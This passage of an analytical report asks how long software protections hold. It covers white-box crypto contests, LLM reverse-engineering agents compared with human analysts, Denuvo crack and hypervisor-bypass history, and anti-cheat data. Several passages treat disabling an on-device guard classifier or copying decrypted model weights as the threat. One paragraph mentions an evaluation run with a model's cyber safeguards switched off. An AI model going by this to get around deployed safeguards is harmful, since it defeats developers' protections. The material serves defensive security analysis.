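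The contest rules made this harder (WhibOx, 2021). A program had to produce the same signature whenever it received the same message, but designers could choose how it derived k. If an attacker can disturb a run so that k stays the same while another part of the signature changes, she gets the pair of signatures she needs to calculate the key. *Attacks Against White-Box ECDSA and Discussion of Countermeasures* finds ECDSA programs especially vulnerable to such faults. It proposes masking the sensitive values with random numbers, which would prevent the attacks or at least make them more difficult.

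Most teams in these contests leave little record of what they tried, but the team that broke the most programs in 2021 published its methods in *ECDSA White-Box Implementations* (Barbu, Beullens and colleagues, 2022). The paper also explains the scoring, which rewarded designers for fast programs as well as long survival. The team tried each of its attacks on every program in the contest, so its results show which programs resisted each method. The winning times alone don't show this, because a program the team failed to break looks the same as one it never attacked.

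The time it takes to break a contest program may underestimate or overestimate how long a real product would resist attack. Contestants receive the source code of programs that only encrypt or sign. In a real app, an attacker would first have to find the cipher among millions of machine instructions, which should take longer. But contestants had dozens of targets to choose from and a few months to attack them, whereas a skilled group with no deadline may focus on a single popular app.

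The prizes may also have made some recorded survival times too long. In 2021, an attacker received as many points as the program had earned by the time she broke it. Someone who had already found the key could therefore gain by waiting to submit it, at the risk that another team would submit it first.

The contest also measures how long it takes to recover a key, but an attacker may not need the key to steal an encrypted model, because a device's owner can copy the decrypted weights from memory.

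### AI agents against people

Since 2025, language models have become good enough to do much of this work. A reverse-engineering agent is a language model that runs the analysis tools on its own, selects which parts of a program to examine, and writes up the results.

Doria and colleagues compared nine models with the 48 people whose recordings they had analysed. People and agents examined the same two small programs with the same kind of tool but could not run them. A grader awarded up to seven points for understanding each program. On the first program, the ten best people averaged 6.7 points in 75 minutes. The three best models (GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3) scored between 6.6 and 6.8 in about 10 minutes. On the second program, people averaged 5.5 points in 47 minutes, and the three models scored between 6.0 and 6.2 in 11 minutes. The other six models did much worse, and two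 of them scored zero on the first program in all five attempts.

The agents also worked differently. They jumped from one part of the program to another, rarely went back, and never used the renaming and annotation tools. This works as long as the whole program fits into the model's working memory (its context window). In a sample of real software, about 39 percent of Windows application files produced decompiled code too large for a one-million-token window. A program's size can therefore hinder an agent even when the developers didn't intend it as a protection.

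Smaller models did much better when the researchers prepared the input for them. Gemma 4 31B, which runs on a single graphics card, scored 3.2 on the first program when it had to operate the tools itself, but 6.8 when the researchers gave it the whole decompiled program at once. An attacker can run this model at home, where no AI company can refuse her requests or close her account.

The comparison is careful, but the paper doesn't report that either program was obfuscated. Both had also been public before some of the models' training ended, so the models may have seen the source code, which can affect results. Benkraouda and colleagues tested nine Claude and GPT-5 models on 88 reverse-engineering puzzles and found that models could answer some well-known ones from the descriptions, without the program. They recalled hardly any from a second collection, and most solutions still worked after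 the researchers changed names or reworded descriptions. When agents failed on hard puzzles, it was usually because they didn't understand the algorithm or the conditions on its input, and a bigger budget seldom helped.

A comparison on obfuscated code does exist, but for short snippets and small models. In *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension* (2026), 50 students had 75 minutes to predict the output of 12 snippets with pencil and paper. Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, gave the same kind of task to seven models with at most 8 billion parameters:

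| Version of the code | Students correct | Best model correct |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 40% | 64% |
| Meaningless names | 39% | 64% |
| Misleading names | 38% | 52% |
| Flattened control flow | 34% | 57% |
| Meaningless names and flattening | 31% | 56% |

Control-flow flattening cuts a program into blocks and adds a dispatcher that selects which block runs next. It lowered the scores of both the students and the best model, while misleading names lowered the model's score much more than the students' overall score. Five of the seven models scored below 16 percent even on plain code, so obfuscation could not lower their scores much further. The snippets had fewer than 15 lines, and even the students the paper calls experts were undergraduates. Predicting an output on paper is also unlike a real attack, where a device owner can run the code and read the answer.

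Other tests without a human comparison also show that common obfuscations can still work against language models. *Challenges and Future Directions in Agentic Reverse Engineering Systems* (2026) cites a study in which flattening and bogus branches each cut the success rate of decompilation by more than 70 percent. In *Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?* (2026), reasoning ability and specialist knowledge mattered more than a model's size, and training a model specifically for deobfuscation helped more than broad training on the subject. If that holds, an attacker could get further with a modest model trained for deobfuscation than with a much larger general one.

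### Agents against realistic protections

*The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues, 2026) presents SRE-Bench, the most realistic test so far, which was designed to avoid the problems of small programs and known answers. Experts spent more than 5,000 hours writing 19 private programs, averaging about 17,000 lines of code each. They also wrote 44 protections, more than half of which have no public implementation. The resulting 262 versions each come with six tasks, such as triggering a hidden feature in a game or decoding files in an unknown format.

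With the rest of the build unchanged, the protections reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's average score from 4.69 to 2.50 out of 6. Weaker models' scores fell to almost zero, while GPT-6 Astra kept most of its score. Each point cost GPT-6 Astra 1.5 times as much on protected programs, compared with up to 35.3 times as much for weaker models. The protections were therefore a nearly complete defence against the weaker models but only moderately raised costs for GPT-6 Astra, which came out just months later.

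In Astra's best result, at least one of its four attempts was fully correct in 99.2 percent of cases. But this was an internal evaluation with no budget limit and with the model's cyber safeguards switched off, and Astra often failed to identify the correct attempt. In the standard public setting, GPT-5.6 Sol fully solved 31.5 percent of the versions and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 26.9 percent. An ordinary attacker may not have access to an unrestricted model, but she may not need the model to identify the correct attempt, because she can try all four patches and see which one disables the guard.

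Spence and colleagues found that removing function and variable names hindered agents a great deal, while compiler optimisation, a classic obstacle for human analysts, made little difference. Losing meaningful names also hindered Ceccato's students more than extra branches did. But meaningless names had no effect on the best small model in the snippet test, and the strongest agents in Doria and colleagues' experiment did about as well without the original names as with them. Names may help most in a large program, where an attacker has to find the relevant code before analysing it. Removing them also takes little effort and doesn't slow the program down.

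No controlled study yet seems to have compared the strongest agents with human experts on the same heavily protected program. SRE-Bench includes heavy protections, and Doria and colleagues report matched human times, but only for two small programs. Multiplying one result by the other would be a guess, because a protection may slow people and agents by different factors.

Defenders have started to design obfuscation specifically against agents. *Hardening JavaScript Programs against LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection* (2026) describes a tool that rewrites programs according to a set of rules. Finding the rules took about 433 hours and $731. Applying them to 40 programs then took an average of 45 minutes and $1.94 each, although half of the programs took less than 12 minutes. This makes it practical for a developer to obfuscate each release afresh. But if a newer model could defeat the rules,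 the developer would have to repeat the search, and an attacker could use that model on an old copy of the app they had kept.

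## The field record of Denuvo from 2014 to 2026

Denuvo is copy protection for computer games that has been sold to publishers since 2014. Crackers (people who strip copy protection from software) have attacked it ever since. Its record covers conditions that contests and student experiments couldn't reproduce: heavily protected commercial programs, attackers with no deadline, and a developer that releases new versions in response to successful attacks.

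Denuvo's sales and marketing director, Thomas Goebl, said the company aims to help publishers "to secure the initial sales windows of their games", according to PCGamesN's *Denuvo-protected games will continue to get cracked faster and faster*. The company doesn't promise to keep pirates out for good, so how long Denuvo takes to crack matters mostly in the first weeks after a game comes out.

### How the protection works

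Older copy protection often relied on a single check, such as whether the original disc was in the drive. According to Tom's Hardware's *A brief history of Denuvo DRM and the new hypervisor bypass*, someone with moderate skills could bypass that check in an afternoon.

Denuvo ties each copy to a particular PC. When a customer first starts the game, the software takes a fingerprint of the PC's hardware, and Denuvo's server returns a ticket that is valid only for that fingerprint. If a pirate copies the game and its ticket to another PC, the fingerprint no longer matches. Each customer gets a limited number of activations, and the game has to contact the server again from time to time.

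A cracker could still delete a check that only compared the ticket with the hardware. Denuvo makes this harder by weaving its checks into code that the game needs. In a simplified example, suppose a character should jump 12 units high. The protected game stores 5 instead of 12 and adds a value that it calculates from the ticket and the hardware. That value is 7 on the right PC and a different number on any other. If the cracker deletes the calculation, the jump fails. She has to work out the missing value and put it back, then find the next place where the game does something similar. Antipov writes in *Почему Denuvo так сложно взломать* that an analyst who has dealt with one mechanism still faces hundreds of checks, along with false branches.

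Denuvo also obfuscates this code. Around 2018 it added a layer of VMProtect's virtualisation, which translates code into instructions for an invented processor. A cracker has to work out what those instructions do before she can look for the missing value.

All of this slows the program down, although how much is disputed. Players have long complained of stuttering, while Denuvo maintains that its protection doesn't affect performance. Tom's Hardware warns that virtualising the wrong parts of a game can undo weeks or months of careful optimisation. The same constraint would apply to a model on a phone. A developer could virtualise the few lines that compare a guard classifier's score with its threshold without much slowdown, but virtualising the billions of multiplications that produce the score would probably make the classifier too slow to use.

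### From months to hours, 2014 to 2019

Crackers needed about a month to defeat Denuvo's first version, which was unusually long at the time. Tom's Hardware describes about a year and a half of immunity after an upgrade, but crackers did break some games in that period, after weeks or months of work. They took four months to crack *Doom*, released in May 2016. Some piracy groups gave up because they couldn't crack *Just Cause 3* quickly enough to stay relevant.

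Neither side expected this to last. In PC Gamer's *The state of PC piracy in 2016* (2016), Denuvo's Blaukovitsch and a member of the piracy scene known as Overkill agreed that the product's dominance would end. A year later, times to break had fallen to days and sometimes hours:

| Game | Released | Time to break |
|---|---|---|
| Resident Evil 7 | 2017 | within 7 days |
| Total War: Warhammer 2 | 2017 | within 24 hours |
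| Assassin's Creed Odyssey | 2018 | 36 days |
| FIFA 19 | 2018 | 63 days |
| Shadow of the Tomb Raider | 2018 | 64 days |
| Ace Combat 7 | 2019 | 13 days |
| Resident Evil 2 | 2019 | 6 days |
| Far Cry New Dawn | 2019 | 6 days |
| Metro Exodus | 2019 | 4 days |
| Devil May Cry 5, Rage 2 | 2019 | same day, from an unprotected copy |

The figures for 2017 come from PCGamesN and the rest from PC Gamer's *Denuvo DRM cracks seem to be happening faster and faster* (2019).

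Denuvo's protection collapsed in 2017 because crackers changed their method. Until then, they had analysed each game and modified its code. Voksi, a member of the cracking scene, told PCGamesN that groups had learned to generate keys that Denuvo accepted as genuine, which took them about a day. The protection stayed in the game and ran normally, so this was a bypass rather than a crack. The difficulty of the checks woven into the game's code no longer mattered, because every check passed.

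Denuvo's customers and developers responded by adding more layers of protection. Ubisoft put a second protection around Denuvo in *Assassin's Creed Origins*, and the VMProtect layer followed. In 2018, many games again went uncracked for weeks or months, although a few, such as *Hitman 2*, were cracked within a day. By 2019 most of the gain had disappeared. Upgrades seem to have given Denuvo months of protection at a time, until someone found a method that worked on the whole version. The moderators of CrackWatch, a Reddit forum that tracks which games pirates have cracked, noted in 2017 that upgrading from version three to version four had taken Denuvo months.

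### Counting the games that nobody has cracked

Averaging the last column of the table would be misleading, because a list of cracked games leaves out the games whose protection held. *Anno 1800* was still uncracked after a month when PC Gamer published its list, and nobody knew how much longer it would last. Statisticians call such a case censored. Medical researchers use survival analysis to handle the same problem when a trial ends while some patients are still alive.

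Take five invented games. Crackers break three of them, on days 5, 8 and 40. The publisher of a fourth removes the protection on day 30, before anyone has cracked it. The fifth is still uncracked on day 100, when the study ends. The three cracked games average

(5 + 8 + 40) / 3 = 17.7 days,

which ignores the two that did best or left early. The usual remedy, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, uses each game for as long as it was under observation. Every time a crack appears, it multiplies the share of games still protected by the fraction that survived that day:

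S(t) = product of (1 − d / n) over all days up to t on which a crack appeared,

where d is the number of games cracked that day and n is the number that were still protected and under observation just before.

| Day | Event | Games at risk (n) | Estimated share uncracked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | crack | 5 | 4/5 = 80% |
| 8 | crack | 4 | 80% × 3/4 = 60% |
| 30 | protection removed | 3 | 60% |
| 40 | crack | 2 | 60% × 1/2 = 30% |
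| 100 | study ends | 1 | 30% |

The curve first drops to 50 percent or below on day 40, so the estimated median time to break is 40 days, more than twice the average for the games that were cracked. The game that left on day 30 counts as unbroken until then and is excluded afterward.

With so few games, a single case can change the result a lot. If the third crack had come on day 60, the median would be 60. The method also assumes that games leave the study for reasons unrelated to how soon someone would have cracked them. If a publisher heard that a crack was nearly ready and removed the protection first, the estimated time to a crack would be too long.

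For early 2019, the correction makes little difference. Adding *Anno 1800* to the four games in the table that crackers broke without an unprotected copy gives an estimated median of 6 days, compared with an average of 7.25 days for the four alone. These five games are only some of the roughly dozen Denuvo games released by then.

Between 2020 and 2025, by contrast, apparently only two crackers were working on Denuvo, first Empress and then voices38, and most protected games remained uncracked. If fewer than half the games in a group are ever cracked, the survival curve never reaches 50 percent, so there is no median time to crack. An average could still be calculated from the cracked games, but it would describe only that minority.

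### A bypass beneath the operating system

In December 2025, a group called MKDev demonstrated a new kind of bypass on *Persona 5 Royal*. By early 2026, pirates were using the method on major new games. They bypassed Denuvo in *Resident Evil Requiem* within hours of its release (Tom's Hardware says one hour) and in *Crimson Desert* on the day it came out. They also bypassed it in *Assassin's Creed Shadows*, which had long gone uncracked.

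The bypass relies on the processor's privilege levels, known as rings. Ordinary programs run in ring 3, and the core of the operating system runs in ring 0. A hypervisor is software that runs beneath an operating system, at a level engineers informally call ring −1. Denuvo installs no drivers and runs in ring 3. When it requests information about the machine from the processor, a hypervisor can intercept the request and return false data, so that a pirated copy receives the same data it would on a paying customer's PC. TorrentFreak, a news site that covers piracy, notes that the game itself remains largely untouched.

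This let pirates do much of the work once instead of repeating it for every game. If a crack takes c days per game, n games take n × c days. If a bypass takes B days to develop and a days to adapt to each game, n games take B + n × a days. Suppose, for illustration, that a crack takes 60 days, the bypass takes 180 days to develop, and adapting it takes one day. For three games, the two approaches would take about the same time. For 60 games, the cracks would take 3,600 days and the bypass 240.

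No one has published the real figures, but the pace of releases suggests the same. Sobiraj (2026) reports in *DenuvOwO Cracks gehören nun offenkundig der Geschichte an* that DenuvOwO, a group that specialised in this method, bypassed the protection of more than 60 games before it disbanded in September 2026. TorrentFreak adds that the bypasses also work on other copy protection. Making the code in each game twice as hard to read would not have doubled DenuvOwO's work, because its members didn't need to read most of the code.

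The early bypasses shifted part of the burden to players of the pirated games, who had to switch off several of Windows' main defences against malicious software and install a hypervisor made by strangers. The hypervisor has full control of the computer, so even an unintentional bug in it could let someone else take over the machine. PCs with Intel processors also had stability and performance problems. FitGirl, who compresses pirated games for easier download, at first refused to distribute the bypasses. She changed her mind after their makers removed some of the riskiest requirements, but she still labels them and promises to replace them with ordinary cracks where those exist.

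A time to break of a few hours therefore applies only to people willing to take these risks. VGC's *Denuvo sues game hacker for releasing ‘cracks’ for 26 games* (2026) reports that some players were unwilling and waited for cracks instead. Someone who wants to switch off a guard classifier on her own spare phone may be less cautious, because she doesn't need to keep her savings or private messages on it.

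Cracking also got faster. *Voices38 brachte fünf Denuvo-Cracks auf einen Streich* (Sobiraj, 2026) reported on 7 September 2026 that voices38 had published five cracks at once after a 21-day break. That is about four days per game if all the work took place during the break, but the cracker may have started much earlier. Months before, voices38 had announced that tools for Denuvo's 2024 version were ready and that the 2025 version was next, according to GSMinfo's *Куди зник voices38, найвідоміший зламувач Denuvo* (2026). A cracker can reuse tools built for one version on many games, though each game still needs some individual work.

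### Irdeto's update

Irdeto, which owns Denuvo, told TorrentFreak in early 2026 that it was working on updated versions for the affected games and that these wouldn't need to run beneath Windows. KiriGiri, who releases bypasses, had argued that Denuvo could never properly detect them from ring 3. TorrentFreak suggested that the software might still detect a hypervisor from the processor's identification data or small delays in its responses. FitGirl thought that Irdeto might require a new licence ticket every day, which would annoy paying customers and might not stop the bypass.

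The racing game *Star Wars: Galactic Racer*, released on 6 October 2026, used an updated version of Denuvo, and the usual bypass made the game crash. One bypass developer blamed the new version and expected to find a way around it eventually, as PlayGround.ru's *Irdeto улучшила защиту Denuvo в Star Wars* reports. By the end of the month, a group called ARTIFACT had released working bypasses for this game and for *Planet Zoo 2*, which also used the updated protection, according to PlayGround.ru's *ARTIFACT выпустили гипервизор-взломы для Star Wars*. In November, voices38 released a full crack.

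The update therefore protected *Galactic Racer* for about three weeks, compared with a few hours for other games that year. Three weeks covers a good part of the period in which a publisher earns most of its money. But the protection didn't last as long as it had in 2016 or 2018, and a single new bypass ended it for two games at once. If each update keeps working for only three weeks, Irdeto would need a new one for nearly every major release, as the earlier renewal calculation suggests.

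DonanımHaber's *Korsan oyunlara darbe* repeated a claim that the update had made about 60 games uncrackable. The claim is unlikely to be true, because an update can't reach copies that pirates have already downloaded. The figure resembles DenuvOwO's total of bypassed games, so someone may have confused the two. Neither Irdeto nor the game's developer had commented officially on the change.

Microsoft may also help. In November 2026, it announced Windows Baseline Protection, which combines eight existing security mechanisms into one check. Any program will be able to use it to confirm that all eight are on, and refuse to start if they aren't. GSMinfo's *Microsoft разрабатывает новую систему защиты для Windows 11* (2026) notes that this could stop bypasses that require players to disable some of these mechanisms. Microsoft plans the full launch for 2027, and Denuvo hasn't said that it will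 use the feature. The check would be more useful if the hardware signed its result. A hypervisor beneath Windows might be able to falsify a result that comes only from Windows, but forging an attestation signed by the hardware would be much harder.

### Legal action as a defence

Denuvo also sued the cracker voices38 in a federal court in California on 14 September 2026 for defeating its protection in 26 games. Denuvo doesn't own the copyright in these games, so it sued under the ban on circumventing technical protections in the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, as Tom's Hardware's *Denuvo sues anonymous game cracker ‘voices38’ over alleged DRM circumvention* explains. It asked for damages and a court order that would also cover future games.

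Denuvo didn't know whom it was suing. Its leads were a Discord account, a Reddit account and seven Steam profiles. In October, the court let it demand the owner's details from Discord, Reddit and Valve, which runs Steam. Van der Sar reports in *Denuvo Fails to Unmask Game Cracker 'voices38', Eyes Private Tracker and Crypto* that Discord had only a deleted account with no email or IP address, and that Reddit objected and handed over nothing. Valve produced records for the seven profiles, but the billing names differed, and the billing and login data pointed to countries including Germany, Brazil, India and Kazakhstan. In November, Denuvo asked for another 90 days to identify and serve the defendant.

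On Reddit, voices38 had written that everything would continue as normal. No new cracks appeared for several weeks, which prompted speculation that the suit had worked. But voices38 cracked *Atomfall* in October and then *Phantom Blade Zero* less than a month after its release. *Phantom Blade Zero* had already sold more than 4 million copies across all platforms, according to eTeknix's *Phantom Blade Zero’s Denuvo Protection Has Been Cracked*.

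The suit may have had more effect on people it didn't name. Two weeks after Denuvo filed it, reports spread that DenuvOwO had disbanded. CrackWatch's account on X gave the lawsuit as the reason, and a member reportedly confirmed the breakup. The timing fits that explanation, but the explanation is second-hand. According to GSMinfo, a popular piracy forum also removed links to DenuvOwO's releases and blocked some users, presumably to reduce its legal risk.

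The bypass method outlasted DenuvOwO. When *Galactic Racer* came out, just over a week after the reports about the group, players were already asking why ARTIFACT hadn't bypassed it yet. Sobiraj reports that a user of the piracy forum suspected DenuvOwO's releases contained the bypass's source code, which would make it easy for others to continue the work. Legal action can remove a skilled person from a small field. That would have mattered a great deal when only two crackers were active, but it matters less once the knowledge is public.

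A developer of on-device AI could bring similar claims against someone who publishes a patch that disables a guard classifier. But the suit against voices38 was possible only because the cracker publishes releases under a recognisable name and talks to fans. Someone who copies a model's weights for her own use publishes nothing, so the developer has nobody to sue.

### What a delay is worth

Publishers pay for Denuvo because delaying a crack has a measurable value. *Revenue effects of Denuvo digital rights management on PC video games*, by William Volckmann of the University of North Carolina, tries to estimate that value using 86 Denuvo games released on Steam between September 2014 and the end of 2022, as heise online's *Games* reports. Steam doesn't publish sales figures, so Volckmann estimated them from new user reviews and active player counts, according to KitGuru's *Study shows Denuvo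 is only effective up to 12 weeks after release*.

Comparing sales of cracked and uncracked games could be misleading if, for example, crackers preferred popular games. Volckmann found no sign that price, user ratings or other characteristics predicted how quickly a game was cracked. He therefore treated the timing of cracks as essentially random, which let him attribute a drop in sales after a crack to the crack itself.

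The revenue a game lost to a crack depended strongly on when the crack appeared. WN Hub's *Cracking Denuvo protection in the release week results in a 20% drop* (2024) puts the loss at about 20 percent of the total revenue the game would have earned with its protection intact for a crack in the release week, 5 percent for one after six weeks, and almost nothing after twelve. If a crack reduces later sales by the same proportion whenever it appears, these figures imply that a game earns only about a quarter of its revenue after week six.

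Press reports often mix up two of the study's findings. Tom's Hardware's *Publishers face 20% game revenue reduction if Denuvo DRM is cracked quickly* quotes the finding that piracy reduces mean total revenue by 20 percent when crackers break Denuvo quickly. HotHardware's *Study Claims Quick Denuvo DRM Cracks Will Cost Game Publishers Big Money* quotes a different finding, that Denuvo protects a mean of 15 percent and a median of 20 percent of total revenue. This second finding is across the games in the study, some of which Denuvo protected for only a short time. The history in Tom's Hardware merges the two by reporting that a cracked game earns about 20 percent less in its first twelve weeks, whatever the date of the crack.

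The mean could be lower than the median because Denuvo was cracked early on a minority of games and only after a long delay on most. In a simplified example where it saved 20 percent for three games out of four and nothing for the fourth, the mean would be 15 percent and the median 20 percent.

Volckmann saw little reason to keep Denuvo in a game for more than three months, since many players dislike it and it can cause technical problems. Some publishers remove it after the launch period. But his data end three years before the hypervisor bypasses. His estimate of the loss from an early crack may still apply, though it may overstate the damage from a bypass that many pirates are afraid to install. The average saving of 15 percent may no longer hold, because it came from years in which most games went uncracked for a good while.

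Few AI products need protection for such a short time. A guard classifier, for example, has to work for as long as people use the app. Protection that lasts twelve weeks would save a game publisher nearly all the revenue at stake, but it would leave a guard classifier open to bypass for most of the time it is in use.

### How far to trust the record

A game may go uncracked for a long time because its protection is strong or because nobody tried very hard to break it. Volckmann found that a game's characteristics didn't predict an early crack, but TechSpot adds that piracy groups had to be interested in the game in the first place. Crackers also ignored some games for practical reasons. *Mortal Kombat 11* and *The Division 2* depend so heavily on online servers that PC Gamer considered a crack especially difficult or pointless. Between 2020 and 2025, two people couldn't have cracked every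 new release even if each one had been fairly easy. Denuvo was partly responsible for the shortage of crackers, since the difficulty of the work had driven groups away. But this advantage disappeared within months once a new group found a method that took less work.

Pirates got other games without defeating Denuvo. The Steam version of *Rage 2* had Denuvo, but the version in the publisher's own shop didn't, so pirates could work from that one. *Devil May Cry 5* became available on its first day in a similar way. A study of Denuvo's technical strength should count these games as censored on day 0, even though they were failures for their publishers. App developers can make the same mistake by encrypting a model in one version of an app and leaving it readable in another.

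Much of the record also comes from people who took part in the contest. *Denuvo may have reached the end* (Maruccia, 2026) reported that pirates could get every known Denuvo game on PC through a crack or a bypass. It relied on FitGirl, who had called Denuvo "fully useless", and on a list maintained by CrackWatch. It also mentioned a few virtual-reality games without a proper release. In October, *Galactic Racer* resisted for about three weeks, so even a correct list would have gone out of date. Denuvo, in turn, has reasons to emphasise its successes. The release dates of individual cracks are more reliable than either side's general claims, because many people download a crack and would notice if it didn't work.

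Even these dates show only when a crack became public. Crackers may delay a release for testing, or release several cracks together, as voices38 did in September. Cracks kept for private use never appear in the record. Game crackers usually want an audience, but a company that extracts a competitor's model has good reason to keep it secret.

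## Field records of anti-cheat software, disc keys and Android device checks

Once pirates have downloaded a game, its publisher can't update their copies. The operator of an online game has more control, because a player who refuses the latest version can't join a match. The makers of anti-cheat software, Blu-ray and HD DVD disc keys, and Android's device checks can all replace a broken part after release and withhold something from anyone who still uses the old one.

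### How anti-cheat software watches a game

The most common cheats in shooting games are aimbots, which aim for the player, and wallhacks, which show opponents through walls. Both read positions and other values from the game's memory. The cheater is attacking their own device and wants the same kind of memory access as someone copying a decrypted model.

*Anti-Cheat* (Collins, Poulopoulos and colleagues, 2024) describes how anti-cheat software works. The software checks the game's files against stored hashes, and does the same for parts of the game's memory during play. It searches for debuggers, known cheating tools and code that another program has inserted into the game. It may also record the serial numbers of the PC's components, so that a banned player can't get around the ban just by opening a new account.

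Most leading anti-cheat systems run partly in the kernel, the core of Windows, where they can inspect other programs and deny them access to the game's memory. Windows normally loads only signed code into the kernel, and cheats aren't signed. Some cheat makers therefore install a genuine signed driver that has a security hole and use it to load their own code. Anti-cheat developers respond by blocking drivers with known holes.

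Anti-cheat developers have an advantage that most developers of software protection lack. Cheat sellers need a product that thousands of customers can run on ordinary Windows, so they can't ask each customer to install a modified operating system. Someone who wants to disable a guard classifier on her own phone has no customers to supply, so she can modify the phone as much as she likes.

*Watching the Watchers* (Collins, Muench and Chothia, 2025) describes a thorough form of renewal, in which one system sends each player a slightly different build and replaces it at intervals. A game usually keeps a value such as a player's health in a predictable place in memory, and cheat makers have to find it again after each update. In this system, memory locations, decryption routines and code layout all vary between builds, so a cheat maker must adapt the cheat to every build or write one that searches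 for what it needs.

An app developer could vary the code around a model in the same way. But every copy of the model would still give the same answers, so an attacker would need to extract only one.

### Prices and downtime as measures of strength

Collins and colleagues compared anti-cheat systems by running 14 tests on each of 11 popular games in late 2023. Most tests imitated one thing a cheat might do, such as changing a game file, attaching a debugger or inserting code. A defence passed if it blocked the attempt at once, or if the game crashed or banned the tester in the same session. They also factored the severity of the response into their ranking.

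The researchers then compared this ranking with the market for cheats. They collected prices from 21 websites and spent 37 days recording which cheats the sellers listed as working:

| Game | Strength rank | Where the anti-cheat runs | Average cheat uptime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valorant | 1 | kernel, from start-up | 50% |
| Fortnite | 2 | kernel | 70% |
| Battlefield 2042 | 3 | kernel | 88% |
| Overwatch 2 | 6 | ordinary program | 74% |
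| Call of Duty: Warzone | 8 | kernel | 72% |
| Counter-Strike 2 | 9 (tied) | ordinary program | 86% |
| Battlefield 1 | 11 | ordinary program | 98% |

Games with stronger protection had more expensive cheats (a correlation of 0.948) with lower uptime (−0.765). A game's player count had almost no correlation with the price of its cheats. The uptime correlation is uncertain because it covers only 11 games, and a standard 95 percent interval would run from about −0.31 to −0.94. The relationship is also loose, and Battlefield 2042, for example, ranked third for protection although its cheats worked more often than those for Counter-Strike 2.

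Running anti-cheat software in the kernel didn't guarantee a strong defence. Warzone's kernel-based system missed all the kernel-based attacks, while Overwatch 2 did better without any kernel component. The tests left out checks on the game company's servers, such as software that looks for inhuman aim, so the results may understate how well games that rely on these checks are protected.

Cheat prices are useful evidence because they reflect what real customers pay. Subscriptions cost from about $10 to $240 a month. If 0.7 to 4 percent of visitors bought something, as is typical for online shops, 80 cheat websites would together have had 30,000 to 174,000 customers a month. This estimate may be too low, because the same method predicted at most 3,699 sales of one seller's cheat for one game over 19 months, while court records showed 5,848.

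Uptime is harder to interpret because sellers report it themselves and have a reason to claim that their products work. It is also averaged across cheats, and a customer needs only one that works. For every game except Rainbow Six Siege, at least one cheat was listed as working throughout the observation period. A Valorant player willing to switch sellers could apparently have cheated for all 37 days, even though average uptime was 50 percent.

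Alangari and Alharbi (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Technical Defenses Against Software-Based Cheating*, also conclude that strong defences make cheating harder but don't end it. In their 2025 talk, Collins, Muench and Chothia cite uptimes of 50 and 86.2 percent, but these match the 2024 figures for Valorant and Counter-Strike 2, so they don't show whether anything has changed.

The study also recorded how quickly cheat makers recovered from an update to the game The Finals that included anti-cheat changes. Five cheats went offline and returned after two to seven days, while others stayed online. If weekly updates always had that effect, those five cheats would be offline 29 to 100 percent of the time.

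### Battlefield 6 in 2026

Electronic Arts (EA), which publishes Battlefield 6, reports the share of matches affected by at least one cheater. The figure includes both confirmed and suspected cheaters, according to EA's *Battlefield 6* (2026), a series of updates on the game's website. It measures how often players encounter cheating, and it is much higher than the share of players who cheat. If every match had 64 players and cheaters were spread at random, a rate of 5 percent would mean that about one player in 1,250 was cheating.

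According to EA_Leeuw, cheating affected about 2 percent of *Battlefield 6* matches at launch. In February 2026, the rate rose from 3.72 to 5.01 percent before EA introduced new detections. EA reported that the rate was down to 2.39 percent at the start of April but reached 4.95 percent on April 19.

The May figures show a fix and the response to it almost day by day. EA had held back several new detections until ranked matches started on 12 May.

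| Date in 2026 | Affected matches | Situation |
|---|---|---|
| 11 May | 5.61% | day before the new detections |
| 19 May | 3.14% | cheat makers begin switching methods |
| End of May | 5.09% | new method in wide use |
| End of June | 6.59% | EA hasn't yet closed the gap |

The new method exploited an exception to Battlefield 6's requirement for a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component that records which software ran as the PC started and signs the record with a key that shouldn't leave the component. EA had let people play if their motherboards had faulty TPM support. Cheat makers began to imitate a TPM or make their PCs look like the exempted ones. By the end of May they had undone 79 percent of the improvement. EA later revised the end-of-May figure to 5.52 percent, which would mean they had undone nearly all of it.

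EA knew about this method before it became popular but didn't want to lock out honest customers. It acknowledged in its June report that allowing time for warnings meant accepting more cheating. By the time strict enforcement began on 28 August, 98.76 percent of players met the requirement. EA said most of the others were faking compliance or had links to cheating or automated play.

The effect of this repair is difficult to judge because EA changed its measure at the same time. Players had inflated the old rate by reporting skilled opponents, especially vehicle crews, as cheaters. The revised rate peaked in mid-July (Kicevski, 2026, *Battlefield 6's July Anti-Cheat Rate Peaked at 5.74% Before Ending at 4.76%*). It then fell until 25 August and rose to 3.24 percent by the end of the month (Kicevski, *Battlefield 6's August Match Infection Rate Fell to 2.89%*). Enforcement can't explain the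 fall because it began three days after the fall ended, though the warnings may have led some cheaters to leave.

Other figures in these reports are weaker evidence of success. In June, 107 of the 112 cheat products and groups that EA was tracking reported failures, detection or downtime, up from 101 of 110 in May, but the share of affected matches also rose. Kicevski's *Battlefield 6 Javelin Anti-Cheat Blocked 439,945 Cheat Attempts in September* reports that EA blocked almost twice as many attempts in September as in June, which could mean better detection, more cheating or both.

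### Repairs that need the hardware makers

Some cheaters avoid running a cheat on the gaming PC by installing a card that reads the PC's memory directly and sends the data to a second computer. Modern PCs have a component called an IOMMU that limits which memory each device can reach. On some motherboards it started working too late, which gave a card time to access memory first.

Riot Games, which makes Valorant, couldn't fix this flaw alone. Its researchers reported it, and Sarvepalli's entry in the CERT vulnerability record says motherboard makers received notice on 14 August 2025. The record's entries were still changing on 17 December. Riot's Mohamed announced that the company's anti-cheat software, Vanguard, would make affected players update their motherboard's firmware. On 19 May 2026, a further update disabled most cheating cards that used storage-device connections, according to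 PC Gamer's *Riot taunts would-be hackers using physical hardware to cheat*. This was about nine months after the makers received notice, far longer than cheat sellers need to adapt to an ordinary game update.

Game companies increasingly rely on the PC's own security features. Riot now lets its Vanguard anti-cheat shut down between games on PCs with enough of these features switched on, but only about 35 percent of its users qualified at first, according to Jacobs in *Riot's always-on anti-cheat is finally getting an off switch*. Call of Duty: Black Ops 7 goes further by using attestation, in which a Microsoft server checks the TPM's record of how the PC started, according to Sims in *Microsoft's new gaming anti-cheat could ping your PC to the cloud*.

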